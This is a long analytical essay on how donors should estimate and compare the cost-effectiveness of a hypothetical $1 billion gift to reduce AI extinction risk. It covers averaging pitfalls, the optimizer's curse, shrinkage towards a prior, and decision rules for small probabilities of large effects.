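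The last reply is convincing for a gift spent from 2027 to 2029, because investors and governments already know that AI is powerful. But the reply doesn't address the argument about commercially useful research, which applies as long as companies can turn safety techniques into better products. The size of that harm depends on how much the lost time would have reduced the risk. Suppose each extra year of preparation would lower the risk by 100 basis points. A gift that brings dangerous AI forward by a week would then raise the risk by about 2 basis points, and one that brings it forward by a month would raise it by about 8, more than half of the judge's mean.

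Sempere's own model of technical safety research counts only the benefit because, he says, such research is relatively harmless.

### Why the mean cost of a basis point is misleading

Funders often ask how much it costs to reduce extinction risk by one basis point. Answering with the average cost can be wrong by an enormous factor, because the mean of dollars per basis point isn't the inverse of the mean of basis points per dollar.

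*Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* gives the example of a project that costs $10,000 and is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. It saves 100 lives on average, so a funder who pays for hundreds of such projects will spend about $100 per life. But the cost per life in the three cases is $10,000, $100 and about $50, which averages roughly $3,400. Nearly all of that average comes from the case where the project saves one life, which contributes almost nothing to the total number of lives saved. The post also links to a published review of criminal justice grants where correcting this averaging mistake changed a result by a factor of ten.

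*1/E(X) is not E(1/X)* explains that if the effect X is lognormal, the cost 1/X is too, with the same σ. Each mean is therefore exp(σ²/2) times its median, so the mean cost is exp(σ²) times the reciprocal of the mean effect.

With the judge's original numbers, the mean effect is 13.3 basis points per $1 billion, or $75 million per basis point. The mean cost per basis point is $533 million, about seven times as much. If the judge raises the 95th percentile to 200, the mean effect rises to 62 basis points per $1 billion, or $16 million per basis point, but the mean cost rises to about $2.5 billion. The gift then looks nearly five times worse by mean cost, even though the judge has become more optimistic about it, because the new fit lowers the 5th percentile from 0.5 to 0.125. If the fit instead uses a different σ on each side of the median to keep the 5th percentile at 0.5, the mean cost is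 about $520 million.

### Sempere's model of technical safety research

Sempere estimated the cost of a basis point from four ranges: the risk that the AI safety community has removed so far (0.01% to 2%), the number of people in it (300 to 10,000), the annual cost per person ($70,000 to $150,000) and the average length of their careers to date (3 to 7 years). He multiplied the last three to get the total cost, then compared it with the reduction in risk. The charity evaluator SoGive, which commissioned the work, suspected that the community might have removed more risk, with fewer people, shorter careers and higher costs per person.

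The simulated mean effect was 0.136 basis points per $1 million, or about $7.4 million per basis point. The median was 0.037, or about $27 million per basis point. But the mean cost in the same simulation was $93.8 billion per basis point, about 13,000 times the inverse of the mean effect.

Sempere notes that the two means generally differ, but the gap can be small, as in his other two models. In one, funders with $3 billion to $15 billion spend all of it and eliminate the entire existential risk of 7% to 30%. In the other, 10 million to 100 million people work for 5 to 50 years to reduce the risk from 100% to zero.

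| Model | Mean cost per basis point | Inverse of the mean effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funders spend everything and remove all the risk | $5.4 million | $3.5 million | 1.6 |
| Humanity mobilises against a certain catastrophe | $6.6 billion | $1.5 billion | 4.3 |
| Technical safety research | $93.8 billion | $7.4 million | About 13,000 |

Only the last model allows the reduction in risk to be close to zero. With the other inputs near the middle of their ranges, the field's total cost is about $813 million. If the field reduces risk by a millionth of a basis point in a simulated draw, the cost per basis point is $813 trillion. One such draw in a million adds $813 million to the mean cost, which is 30 times the median, but does not visibly change the mean effect.

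Sempere's published results are consistent with a beta distribution for the reduction in risk, with a first parameter of about 0.7. If that parameter is 1 or less, the density near zero is so high that the true mean cost is infinite. In that case, the reported mean of $93.8 billion depends on which tiny values the computer happened to draw, and ten times as many draws would typically give a mean 2.7 times as large. The standard deviation is 750 times the mean, which also suggests that a few draws supplied most of the total.

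The mean cost is unreliable because it depends heavily on the shape assumed for that one input. If the reduction in risk followed a lognormal with the same 90% range, the mean cost would be about $394 million per basis point, but the mean effect would hardly change, from 0.136 to 0.119 basis points per $1 million.

### Simulated means that don't settle

Simulation can also fail when the true mean is finite. *Folk Wisdom* compares simulated means with exact ones. For three lognormals with a σ of about 4.8, the simulated means were still off by 19% to 34% after between 1 million and 10 million draws. One of the simulated standard deviations was less than a hundredth of the true value. Most of the mean of such a distribution comes from rare, huge values, and even millions of draws may include too few of them.

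That number of draws was enough to estimate the mean for a 90% range from 10 to 10,000, which has a σ of 2.1. The judge's more optimistic distribution is similarly wide, with a σ of 2.24. With only 1,000 draws from it, the standard error would be 39% of the mean, and with 10,000 draws it would be 12%. With the original σ of 1.40, the errors are about 8% and 2.5%.

Running the simulation several times with different random seeds often exposes the problem. If the means disagree, an exact formula is safer than more draws. *Folk Wisdom* recommends exact formulas for anyone who cares about the far tails, and points out that the product of two lognormals is another lognormal whose shape is known. If the means agree, the problem may still be there, since every run may have missed the same rare values.

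### Which ratio to use

For a gift of fixed size, the donor should average the reduction in risk, in basis points per $1 billion, rather than the cost per basis point. A donor who wants a cost can invert that mean at the end. The average reduction still makes sense if some effects are zero or negative, but the mean cost per basis point becomes infinite or undefined once zero is possible. Negative effects also produce absurd costs. A $1 billion gift that raises the risk by 1 basis point has a cost of minus $1 billion per basis point, while one that raises it by 100 basis points has a cost of minus $10 million per basis point.

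The choice is harder when the cost is also uncertain. Stinnett and Paltiel (1997), in *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty*, argued that health economists should divide the mean cost by the mean effect instead of averaging the ratio. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* originally took the same position, but was revised after readers objected. The revised version gives the example of an intervention that saves one life and is equally likely to cost $10, $1,000 or $1,990. A funder who promises to pay for it once, whatever the price, spends $1,000 per life on average. A funder who gives $6,000 and lets the charity repeat the intervention as often as the money allows saves about 203 lives on average, or about $30 per life.

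Each answer is right for a different kind of funder. Most donors give a fixed sum, so they should average the effect per dollar. In Sempere's model this gives 0.136 basis points per $1 million, while dividing the mean reduction in risk by the mean cost gives about 0.04. The higher figure should be treated with some caution, because his ranges include cases where a field of 300 people removed two percentage points of risk, and such cases pull the mean up. The figure is also an average over past work, not a marginal rate.

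A donor can avoid ratios by calculating the net benefit, which is the value of the effect minus its cost. *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* recommends this alternative, which avoids the ratio's statistical problems. If a donor would pay $100 million for a basis point, as Linch Zhang was willing to, the judge's mean of 13.3 basis points is worth $1.33 billion. Subtracting the $1 billion cost leaves a net benefit of $330 million, so the gift is worth making.

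A donor with the same beliefs who looked at the mean cost of $533 million per basis point would turn the gift down. *Economic Evaluation Under Ambiguity and Structural Uncertainties* (Andrews, 2025) shows that committees deciding on medical treatments could make this error when the benefits are uncertain. In plausible cases, they would approve fewer treatments if they saw costs per unit of benefit than if they saw net benefits. Uncertainty about costs alone wouldn't cause this error.

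## Deciding how much weight optimistic scenarios get

A donor who would pay $100 million to lower the risk by one basis point should make the $1 billion gift if its mean effect is 13 basis points, but most of that mean can come from one optimistic scenario. Suppose a second judge gives the gift a 30% chance of having no effect, a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 5 basis points, and a 10% chance of lowering it by 100. The mean is 0.6 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 13 basis points, and the optimistic scenario accounts for 10 of them, or 77%.

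The table shows what happens if the judge changes the probability of the optimistic scenario and adjusts the middle one to compensate.

| | Optimistic scenario at 2% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the middle scenario | 68% | 60% | 50% |
| Mean effect (bp) | 5.4 | 13 | 22.5 |
| Share of the mean from the optimistic scenario | 37% | 77% | 89% |
| Net benefit at $100 million per bp | −$460 million | $300 million | $1.25 billion |

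The gift is worth making if the optimistic scenario has a probability above about 6.8%, so the decision depends on whether the judge can distinguish a 2% probability from a 10% one.

### Why 2% and 10% are hard to tell apart

People learn to tell probabilities apart by seeing how often things happen, and rare events give them little to learn from. Funders can't observe the true effect of even one gift, but a funder who could observe every gift's effect would still learn slowly. If that funder thought it equally likely that 2% or 10% of gifts have a very large effect, one gift without such an effect should raise their probability for the 2% figure only from 50% to 52%. Reaching 95% would take 35 such gifts in a row.

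*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) points out that people usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight when asked about them. Asking a judge to explain an effect of 500 basis points could therefore lead the judge to give that effect too much weight.

A good forecasting record offers limited reassurance. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests AI models on simulated worlds, found that good calibration on ordinary questions doesn't carry over well to rare events. The models also set their upper percentiles too low over longer periods, so not every forecaster exaggerates extremes. Scoring more forecasts wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the standard scoring formulas cannot distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail (*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, 2024).

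### Questions to ask about an optimistic scenario

Since introspection can't settle the probability, the judge needs to examine what else would have to be true if the scenario were right.

The easiest way to check an estimate of 100 basis points per $1 billion is to scale it up. At a constant rate, $25 billion would remove the whole 25% risk, and Anthropic's founders alone have pledged more than four times that much. A judge who doesn't believe that $25 billion could make AI safe has to assume that returns diminish. If each extra $1 billion removed 4% of the remaining risk, $25 billion would leave a risk of 9%. If the benefit rose with the logarithm of spending, $25 billion on top of the $5.55 billion that nonprofits would spend anyway would leave about 15%. Neither is impossible, but both are large claims about what money can do.

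The judge can also test an estimate against past grants. The main funders gave about $2.4 billion in 2025 and 2026. At 100 basis points per $1 billion, those grants would have lowered the risk by 2.4 percentage points, or more if the best projects got money first. A judge who can't identify grants that might have done this needs a reason to expect more from the next billion. One possible reason is that funders will soon be able to pay for safety research by AI agents, which requires little hiring. But AI companies could use the same agents for their own safety research, which would leave less for the nonprofits to add.

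"The gift pays for the one method that keeps advanced AI under control" describes a result but not the mechanism that produces it. A more useful version would name the line of research, the date by which it has to succeed, the companies that must adopt the method, and what adoption would cost them. If four companies must all adopt it, and each independently has a 70% chance of doing so, the chance that all four do is only 24%.

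The judge should also explain why nobody else has paid for the work. If the risk is extinction, a rate of 100 basis points per $1 billion is about $12.50 per life saved in expectation, which ought to interest any government. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* suggests that promising ideas often go unfunded because they seem odd or uncertain. It gives the example of the philanthropist Katharine McCormick, who was reportedly the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill, then highly controversial. The essay also warns that a funder with a superficial understanding of a field may be drawn to projects that others rejected for good reasons. Neglect is therefore a weak explanation unless the judge can say what deterred other funders.

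Finally, the judge should describe an equally extreme bad case. Coefficient Giving considers the best and worst plausible outcomes of a grant, and gives the example of a badly run advocacy campaign that sets back its cause. If the second judge moves 2 percentage points of probability from "no effect" to a 100-basis-point increase in risk, the mean falls from 13 basis points to 11. If the judge moves 10 points, the two extremes cancel and the mean is 3 basis points. The good case may deserve more weight, since grantmakers choose projects they expect to help. But someone who believes a single law could lower the risk by a percentage point should take seriously the possibility that a badly designed law could raise it by as much.

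### The optimizer's curse

Even if a scenario survives these questions, its estimated benefit may be too high because of how the donor heard about it. Donors mostly hear about projects that already looked good to somebody. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if none of the estimates is biased, because the highest estimate tends to be one with a large error in its favour. Similarly, a contractor who wins a job with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

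Suppose ten projects would each lower the risk by 5 basis points per $1 billion, and a grantmaker estimates each one with an independent error with a σ of 2 on the natural-log scale. About two thirds of the estimates will be within a factor of 7.4 of the truth. But the best-looking project will typically seem 20 times as good as it is, so estimation error alone can produce the optimistic scenario of 100 basis points per $1 billion.

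| Equally good projects compared | How many times too good the best one typically looks, if σ is 1 | If σ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 20 |
| 30 | 7.4 | 54 |
| 100 | 12 | 140 |

The exaggeration is smaller if the projects differ in true value. In Smith and Winkler's example with three options of equal value, the best-looking one seems 0.85 standard errors better than it is. If the true values are one standard error apart, the exaggeration falls to 0.54, and the best-looking option is the best one 73% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54. In their *Correction to* that paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) attributed the lower figure to an error in their simulation.

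The curse also makes poorly understood projects more likely to rank first. Suppose five of the ten equally good projects have a long record, so the errors in their estimates have a σ of only 0.5, while the other five are speculative and their errors have a σ of 2. A speculative project will rank first about 90% of the time.

Spreading the $1 billion over many projects doesn't remove the bias. If grantmakers pick the best-looking project in each of 50 areas, random errors that would normally cancel out will mostly be overestimates, because overestimated projects are more likely to look best. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes the same problem for a sequence of decisions. Assuming that the best-looking option at each stage will perform as estimated makes the whole plan look better than it is.

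The post adds that if all the estimates are equally uncertain, the project with the highest estimate is still the best bet. But taking that estimate at face value is a mistake, and it matters when a donor compares AI safety with malaria nets or decides whether to give at all.

### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have believed without it, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Statisticians call this shrinkage and the starting belief the prior. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) explains it with customer reviews. Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. The website BeerAdvocate handled such cases by giving each beer ten imaginary reviews with the site's average score of 3.66. With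 the same formula, the first restaurant scores 4.70 and the second 3.97.

For the effect of a grant, the calculation works on logarithms, and the size of the likely error takes the place of the number of reviews:

w = σ²(prior) / (σ²(prior) + σ²(error))

ln(adjusted median) = w × ln(estimate) + (1 − w) × ln(prior median)

Suppose a donor's prior for projects of this kind is lognormal, with a median of 2 basis points per $1 billion and a σ of 1.5. An enthusiastic grantmaker estimates 100 basis points, with an error σ of 2.

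1. The weight on the estimate is 2.25 / (2.25 + 4), or 0.36.
2. The adjusted logarithm is 0.36 × 4.605 + 0.64 × 0.693, or 2.10, which gives a median of about 8 basis points.
3. The adjusted variance is 2.25 × 4 / 6.25, or 1.44, so the new σ is 1.2.
4. The mean is 8.2 × exp(0.72), or about 17 basis points.

The estimate of 100 raises the donor's mean from 6 to 17 and the probability of an effect of at least 100 basis points from 0.5% to 1.9%. That probability is much closer to 2% than to the second judge's 10%.

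An error σ of 2 isn't especially pessimistic. Marie Buhl's 70% range for the cost of preparing for a nuclear winter implies a σ of about 3.4. An estimate that rough would get a weight of only 16%.

The answer depends heavily on the prior, as the table shows for the same estimate of 100 and the same error.

| Prior median (bp) | Prior σ | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted median (bp) | Adjusted mean (bp) | Chance of at least 100 bp |
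|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 36% | 1.9 | 3.9 | 0.05% |
| 2 | 1 | 20% | 4.4 | 6.5 | 0.02% |
| **2** | **1.5** | **36%** | **8.2** | **17** | **1.9%** |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 14 | 38 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 61% | 22 | 74 | 16% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 36% | 15 | 30 | 5.5% |

Two people with the same prior median can therefore disagree about whether the optimistic scenario deserves 2% or 16%, because one of them thinks projects vary more. Arguing about how much projects vary is more productive than arguing about the percentages, because the history of philanthropy provides some evidence on that variation.

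The prior should be independent of the estimate it adjusts. The published best guesses of 4 to 40 basis points would make a poor prior for a grantmaker who had read them before producing the estimate of 100. A donor also shouldn't shrink the same number twice. The judge in the interview considered reasons for very small effects before answering, so their median of 5 may need little further adjustment. Figures produced by multiplying a project's claimed benefits together need the most shrinking.

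### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, wrote the 2011 post to criticise donors who rank charities by rough expected-value calculations. Some of them had told GiveWell that charities working to prevent human extinction must be best, since "any imaginable probability of success" would justify supporting them.

He objected that this approach rewards ignorance. Someone following it would let a child drown rather than ruin a $1,000 suit, after guessing, on no real evidence, that $1,000 of medical research saves two lives. Charities would learn to advertise large theoretical benefits and hide the details. Nobody would have much reason to check the highest estimates, although those most need checking.

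His formal argument uses the same kind of shrinkage, with ordinary bell curves instead of lognormals. He measures the value of an action in standard deviations of the prior, which has a mean of zero. If a rough estimate of X has an error that is also as large as X, its weight is 1/(1 + X²), and the adjusted value is

X / (X² + 1)

This is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10, and about 0.001 when X is 1,000. Beyond a certain point, a more impressive claim should make the donor expect less. Karnofsky thinks this is how people should treat a stranger who threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people by magic unless given a few dollars.

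He also uses the formula to criticise donors who divide an optimistic estimate by 10 or 100 and consider the result conservative. A flat discount is the same however extravagant the claim is. If the second judge gives every optimistic scenario a 10% chance, a claim of 100 basis points adds 10 basis points to the mean, and a claim of 2,000 adds 200. Shrinking an estimate of 2,000 towards the prior used above instead gives a mean of about 49.

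In the lognormal model, though, the adjusted value rises with the estimate, from 17 to 49 in this case. The adjusted value falls in Karnofsky's model because he assumes that the error grows as fast as the estimate and that the prior has thin tails. Several of his readers criticized the assumption of thin tails.

### Replies from people who expect large effects

Carl Shulman, an existential risk researcher, replied to GiveWell's follow-up post, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. He argued that no evidence could convince someone with a bell-curve prior that a charity was 100 times as good as one at the 90th percentile, because fraud or a mistake would always seem more likely. Yet vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones, and the smallpox campaign and the Green Revolution in farming also seem to have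 done vastly more good than ordinary charity.

He then followed the prior to an absurd conclusion. For a few million dollars a year over two decades, astronomers found and tracked 90% of the asteroids large enough to cause a catastrophe like the one that killed the dinosaurs. If humanity has a long and populous future, that work was extraordinarily cost-effective. The prior rules out extraordinary cost-effectiveness, so humanity must be heading for extinction or a limited future. This is absurd because nobody should be able to learn humanity's fate just by thinking about charities.

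Karnofsky conceded that a bell curve was unreasonable for lives saved and defended a lognormal instead. The philosopher Toby Ord thought that even a lognormal's upper tail was too thin. The prior in the worked example, which has a σ of 1.5, does badly on Shulman's test. It implies a chance of about 1 in 150,000 that a project is at least 100 times as good as one at the 90th percentile. With a σ of 2.5, the chance is about 1 in 1,100. Anyone who thinks that philanthropy has produced several such projects should probably choose a σ above 1.5 for charity as a whole. The projects that AI safety grantmakers consider may vary less, because they exclude most of the worst and are more similar in kind.

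Karnofsky's answer was that many actions would have looked enormously valuable in a rough calculation, but few turned out to be. He therefore used a prior narrow enough to considerably discount claims like "1% chance of saving the world", and the second judge's optimistic scenario is close to such a claim. GiveWell had also checked a well-known set of figures on the cost-effectiveness of aid and found serious faults in it. That is good evidence that rough estimates tend to be too high, but it comes from global health, where people can check the numbers, whereas estimates about AI could be worse without anyone finding out.

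By 2016 Karnofsky himself was arguing, for Open Philanthropy, that a few enormous successes probably account for much of what philanthropy achieves. He cited the Green Revolution, which is credited with saving over a billion people from starvation, and acknowledged that such examples may suffer from survivorship bias, since people forget the failures. His two positions are compatible, because very large effects can exist even if most estimates of very large effects are wrong. Coefficient Giving, which still looks for rare successes, suspects that its own models and intuitions are "more often optimistic than pessimistic".

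Much of the disagreement is about how quickly large effects become rare. Karnofsky thought his conclusions would hold for any reasonable prior in which the probability of an effect of at least X falls faster than X rises, though he hadn't proved it. The first judge's answers fit a power law with an α of 1, in which that probability falls exactly as fast as X rises.

Both sides agreed that better evidence deserves more weight. In the worked example, a second, independent estimate of 100 basis points with the same error would raise the mean from 17 to 27 basis points. But Karnofsky warned that separate calculations are seldom independent, since they tend to rely on the same data and simplifications. He preferred to look for ways to check a charity's claims against reality. For the $1 billion gift, learning that a company had changed its practices because of earlier nonprofit research would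 help more than another calculation.

The formula is also hard to apply precisely. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for the 2011 post. He wrote in the comments that the mathematics showed that taking estimates literally is misleading, but that using it to make an exact adjustment would be much harder.

### The argument itself may be wrong

The error term in the shrinkage formula covers inputs that are somewhat too high or too low. It doesn't really cover an argument that fails altogether, for example because the research that the gift pays for turns out not to work on more advanced AI systems. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for reports that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the report's argument is sound, then

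P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

where ¬A means that the argument is unsound. A report can only provide the first probability, P(X | A). Suppose it is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if so. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

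One in a thousand is a low estimate of the error rate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. One study found errors in about 11% of statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use found errors in roughly 88% of them. The literature on cost-effectiveness also contains errors, including the mistake in Smith and Winkler's simulation and Sempere's conversion, which made a basis point look 83 times cheaper than it was.

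Ord and colleagues focus on tiny probabilities, which the chance of error pushes up, but they note that it pulls very high estimates down in the same way. For the effect of a gift, the formula becomes

mean effect = (mean if the argument is sound) × P(A) + (mean if it is unsound) × P(¬A)

"Probing the Improbable" suggests splitting P(A), the probability that an argument is sound, into the chances that the background theory is adequate, that the model built on it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct. Suppose the donor thinks there is a 70% chance that safety research done in the next few years will still apply to the most dangerous systems, a 75% chance that, if it does, the grantmaker's account of how the research reaches AI companies is roughly right, and a 95% chance that the arithmetic is correct. Multiplying these gives about 50%. If the argument is sound, the donor keeps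 the adjusted mean of 17 basis points. If it isn't, the estimate of 100 is uninformative and the donor goes back to the prior mean of 6. The overall mean is then about 11.5 basis points.

Karnofsky objected that this approach has the same weakness as a flat discount, because someone can set P(A) at 10% and feel cautious about a claim of any size. The formula is a rule of probability and can't be wrong, but P(A) has to fall as the claim becomes more extreme. An argument that the gift would remove 2,000 of the 2,500 basis points of risk is much more likely to contain a mistake than an argument that it would remove 20, so the donor should give it a lower P(A) even before finding a mistake.

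## Choosing when a small chance of a large effect should drive the money

After a donor has tested and shrunk an estimate, most of its mean may still come from one unlikely scenario. The second judge's scenarios (a 30% chance of no effect, a 60% chance of 5 basis points and a 10% chance of 100) have a mean of 13 basis points, 10 of which come from the last scenario. Even if the donor accepts all of these numbers, philosophers disagree about whether the donor should act on the mean.

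### A likely catastrophe and an unlikely rescue

The chance of a catastrophe is easy to confuse with the chance that a gift will prevent it. In the running example, the first is 25% and the second is only about 1 in 770. Critics sometimes compare worries about AI to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands money by threatening something enormous but absurdly improbable. Price (2023) replies in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the comparison doesn't fit, because people's estimates of the chance of an AI disaster are far from tiny. He also argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

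That is a good reply to someone who thinks the catastrophe is too unlikely to plan for, but not to a donor who worries that their gift probably won't make a difference. At the same rate, a $1 million gift has a 1 in 770,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, however likely the catastrophe is.

Still, an online *Summary* of Christian Tarsney's paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism* points out that real choices of this kind make small changes to middling probabilities. The gift raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 75% to 75.13%. Some rules for handling small probabilities treat that change very differently from a 0.13% chance of winning a prize.

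### Maximising the expected value

The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest mean effect. A donor who makes many independent gifts will probably do the most good this way, because the rare successes make up for the failures. This argument is weaker for a single gift of $1 billion.

The rule also has strange consequences when there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years. The next ticket gives a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and each further swap multiplies the years by ten and makes the probability about 0.1% smaller. Every swap looks worth taking, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another day.

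Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of such choices has one of three unattractive features:

- It can be reckless, and give up any sure benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one.
- It can be timid, and sometimes refuse a slightly lower probability however much larger the prize becomes.
- It can rank options inconsistently, preferring A to B and B to C but not A to C.

Maximizing expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts this because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He argues, for example, that if the total value of the world has an upper limit, the good a donor does today depends on how close the world already is to that limit, and so on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. It seems absurd that a donor should need to know this. Wilkinson defends the argument against other philosophers' objections in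 *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson also raises a problem for his own side. He argues that the evidence supports a probability distribution for the future's value that has no mean. This distribution is like the power laws with infinite means, but with extremes in both directions. If he is right, expected value alone would never rank one real option above another.

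These paradoxes matter less for an estimate in basis points, because the gift can't lower a 25% risk by more than 2,500 basis points. They become serious when a donor multiplies the reduction by the value of a future that might contain trillions of people. A donor who counts only the eight billion people alive today can mostly ignore the paradoxes.

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks but rules out the most sweeping versions of both fanaticism and its opposite. If he is right, two reasonable donors could share the judge's beliefs and make different decisions.

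### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this policy in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that people who maximise expected utility will, in some situations, needlessly and almost certainly end up poor and close to death.

The policy needs a threshold, and any threshold seems arbitrary. If the donor ignores chances below 1 in 10,000, the $1 billion gift counts, because it has a 1 in 770 chance of preventing the catastrophe. But if a thousand donors give $1 million each, then under the same policy each should ignore their own gift's effect, although together they achieve the same thing.

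Results also depend on how finely the donor divides the outcomes. Ten more years of life may be likely even though each exact way of spending them is extremely unlikely. Beckstead and Thomas therefore describe an improved version, which ignores the best and worst ends of a distribution except to break ties. Suppose the donor ignores the best and worst 5% of the second judge's effects. This leaves a 25% chance of no effect, a 60% chance of 5 basis points and a 5% chance of 100. When these chances are rescaled to total 100%, the mean is 8.9 basis points. If the donor ignores only 1% at each end, the mean is 12.2 basis points.

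A donor who would pay $100 million per basis point needs a mean of at least 10, so the decision changes once the donor ignores more than 3.75% of the distribution at each end. That is far more than most people would call negligible. The rule makes almost no difference if the donor instead applies it to whether humanity avoids catastrophe, because both outcomes are common.

The improved version is still timid. Beckstead and Thomas show what is wrong with timidity using a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid theory might rate this raffle at least as highly as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people. Changing the raffle so that it saves 10,000 people in 99% of winning draws and 999 in the other 1% clearly improves it. Each further improvement multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. After 1,000 improvements, the raffle has a 9.9% chance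 of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. It must be better than the original, so the timid theory is wrong.

A donor may have a different reason for ignoring the optimistic scenario. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes low objective chances, such as the odds in a fair lottery, from low credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world works. The judge's 10% is a credence. Someone could trust a one-in-a-million chance in a lottery but distrust the same figure when it comes from a chain of guesses. But a donor who has applied shrinkage and included the chance that an argument is unsound has already accounted for this distrust, and shouldn't discount the scenario again for the same reason.

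### Giving bad results extra weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes a rule that uses every outcome but gives the worse ones more weight. It passes the probability of doing at least a certain amount of good through a risk function, r. For the second judge, the value of the gift is

r(0.7) × 5 + r(0.1) × 95

because there is a 70% chance of at least 5 basis points and a 10% chance of another 95. If r leaves probabilities unchanged, this gives the usual 13. If r squares them, the value is 0.49 × 5 + 0.01 × 95, or 3.4 basis points.

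Squaring probabilities makes a donor very cautious. Given a choice between saving 10 people for certain and a gamble that could save 1,000, a risk-neutral donor prefers the gamble if its chance of success is above 1%, while a donor who squares probabilities would need a chance above 10%.

The result also depends on what the donor is cautious about. The calculation above applies caution to how much the gift lowers the risk. If the donor cares instead about whether humanity avoids catastrophe, the squared probability rises from 0.75² to 0.7513², a difference of 19.5 basis points. The difference without squaring is 13 basis points, so caution makes the gift more attractive. But if the donor cares about whether the gift itself prevents a catastrophe, the chance of success is only 0.13%, and squaring it leaves a value of about 0.02 basis points.

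Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* compares charitable projects using models of all three kinds. The scores in the table are orders of magnitude per $1,000, so a project that scores 3 is about ten times as good as one that scores 2. A negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. Scores are best compared within a column, because units can differ between columns.

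| Project | Expected value | Cautious about preventing a catastrophe | Cautious about the size of the reduction | Cautious about the worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential risk project, long-lasting benefit | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Safer existential risk project, long-lasting benefit | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| Risky existential risk project, shorter benefit | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
| Safer existential risk project, shorter benefit | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
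| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The risky project with a long-lasting benefit comes first on expected value and last in the next two columns. It is less likely than the safer project to have any effect, and more likely to backfire if it does. A donor doesn't need to be extremely cautious to reject such projects. In one of the models, someone who would give up saving 10 people for certain only if the chance of saving 1,000 was at least 3% wouldn't fund any of the existential risk projects. Many of the inputs are guesses, so the changes in ranking are more informative than the exact scores.

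Beckstead and Thomas point out that Buchak's rule doesn't avoid recklessness. A cautious donor needs a larger prize before accepting a tiny chance of winning it, but if value has no upper limit, some prize will always be large enough.

The rule does give donors a reason to diversify, which Buchak discusses in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*. Suppose the donor divides the $1 billion equally between two independent programmes, each with the second judge's distribution but with effects half as large. The mean is still 13 basis points, but the value with squared probabilities rises from 3.4 to 4.5.

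### What the rules imply for the $1 billion gift

Whether these differences matter depends on what else the money could do. Laura Duffy, the Rethink Priorities researcher who built these models, compared existential risk projects with malaria nets, counting only people who live during the next 120 to 180 years. She estimates that, for a risk-neutral donor, a project that lowers the risk by about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion is ten times as good as malaria nets. She treats differences smaller than tenfold as too close to call because the estimates are so rough.

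The next table shows the gift's value in basis points under each rule. In the last column, 2 percentage points of the second judge's probability move from "no effect" to a 100-basis-point increase in risk. The first judge's column uses the original lognormal and leaves out that judge's small chance of harm.

| Rule | First judge | Second judge | Second judge, with a 2% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
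| Expected value | 13.3 | 13 | 11 |
| Ignore the best and worst 1% of effects | 11.2 | 12.2 | 11.2 |
| Ignore the best and worst 5% | 8.8 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Square probabilities of avoiding catastrophe | 20 | 19.5 | 16.5 |
| Square probabilities of lowering the risk | 4.3 | 3.4 | −0.6 |
| Square probabilities of the gift preventing a catastrophe | 0.02 | 0.02 | −4 |

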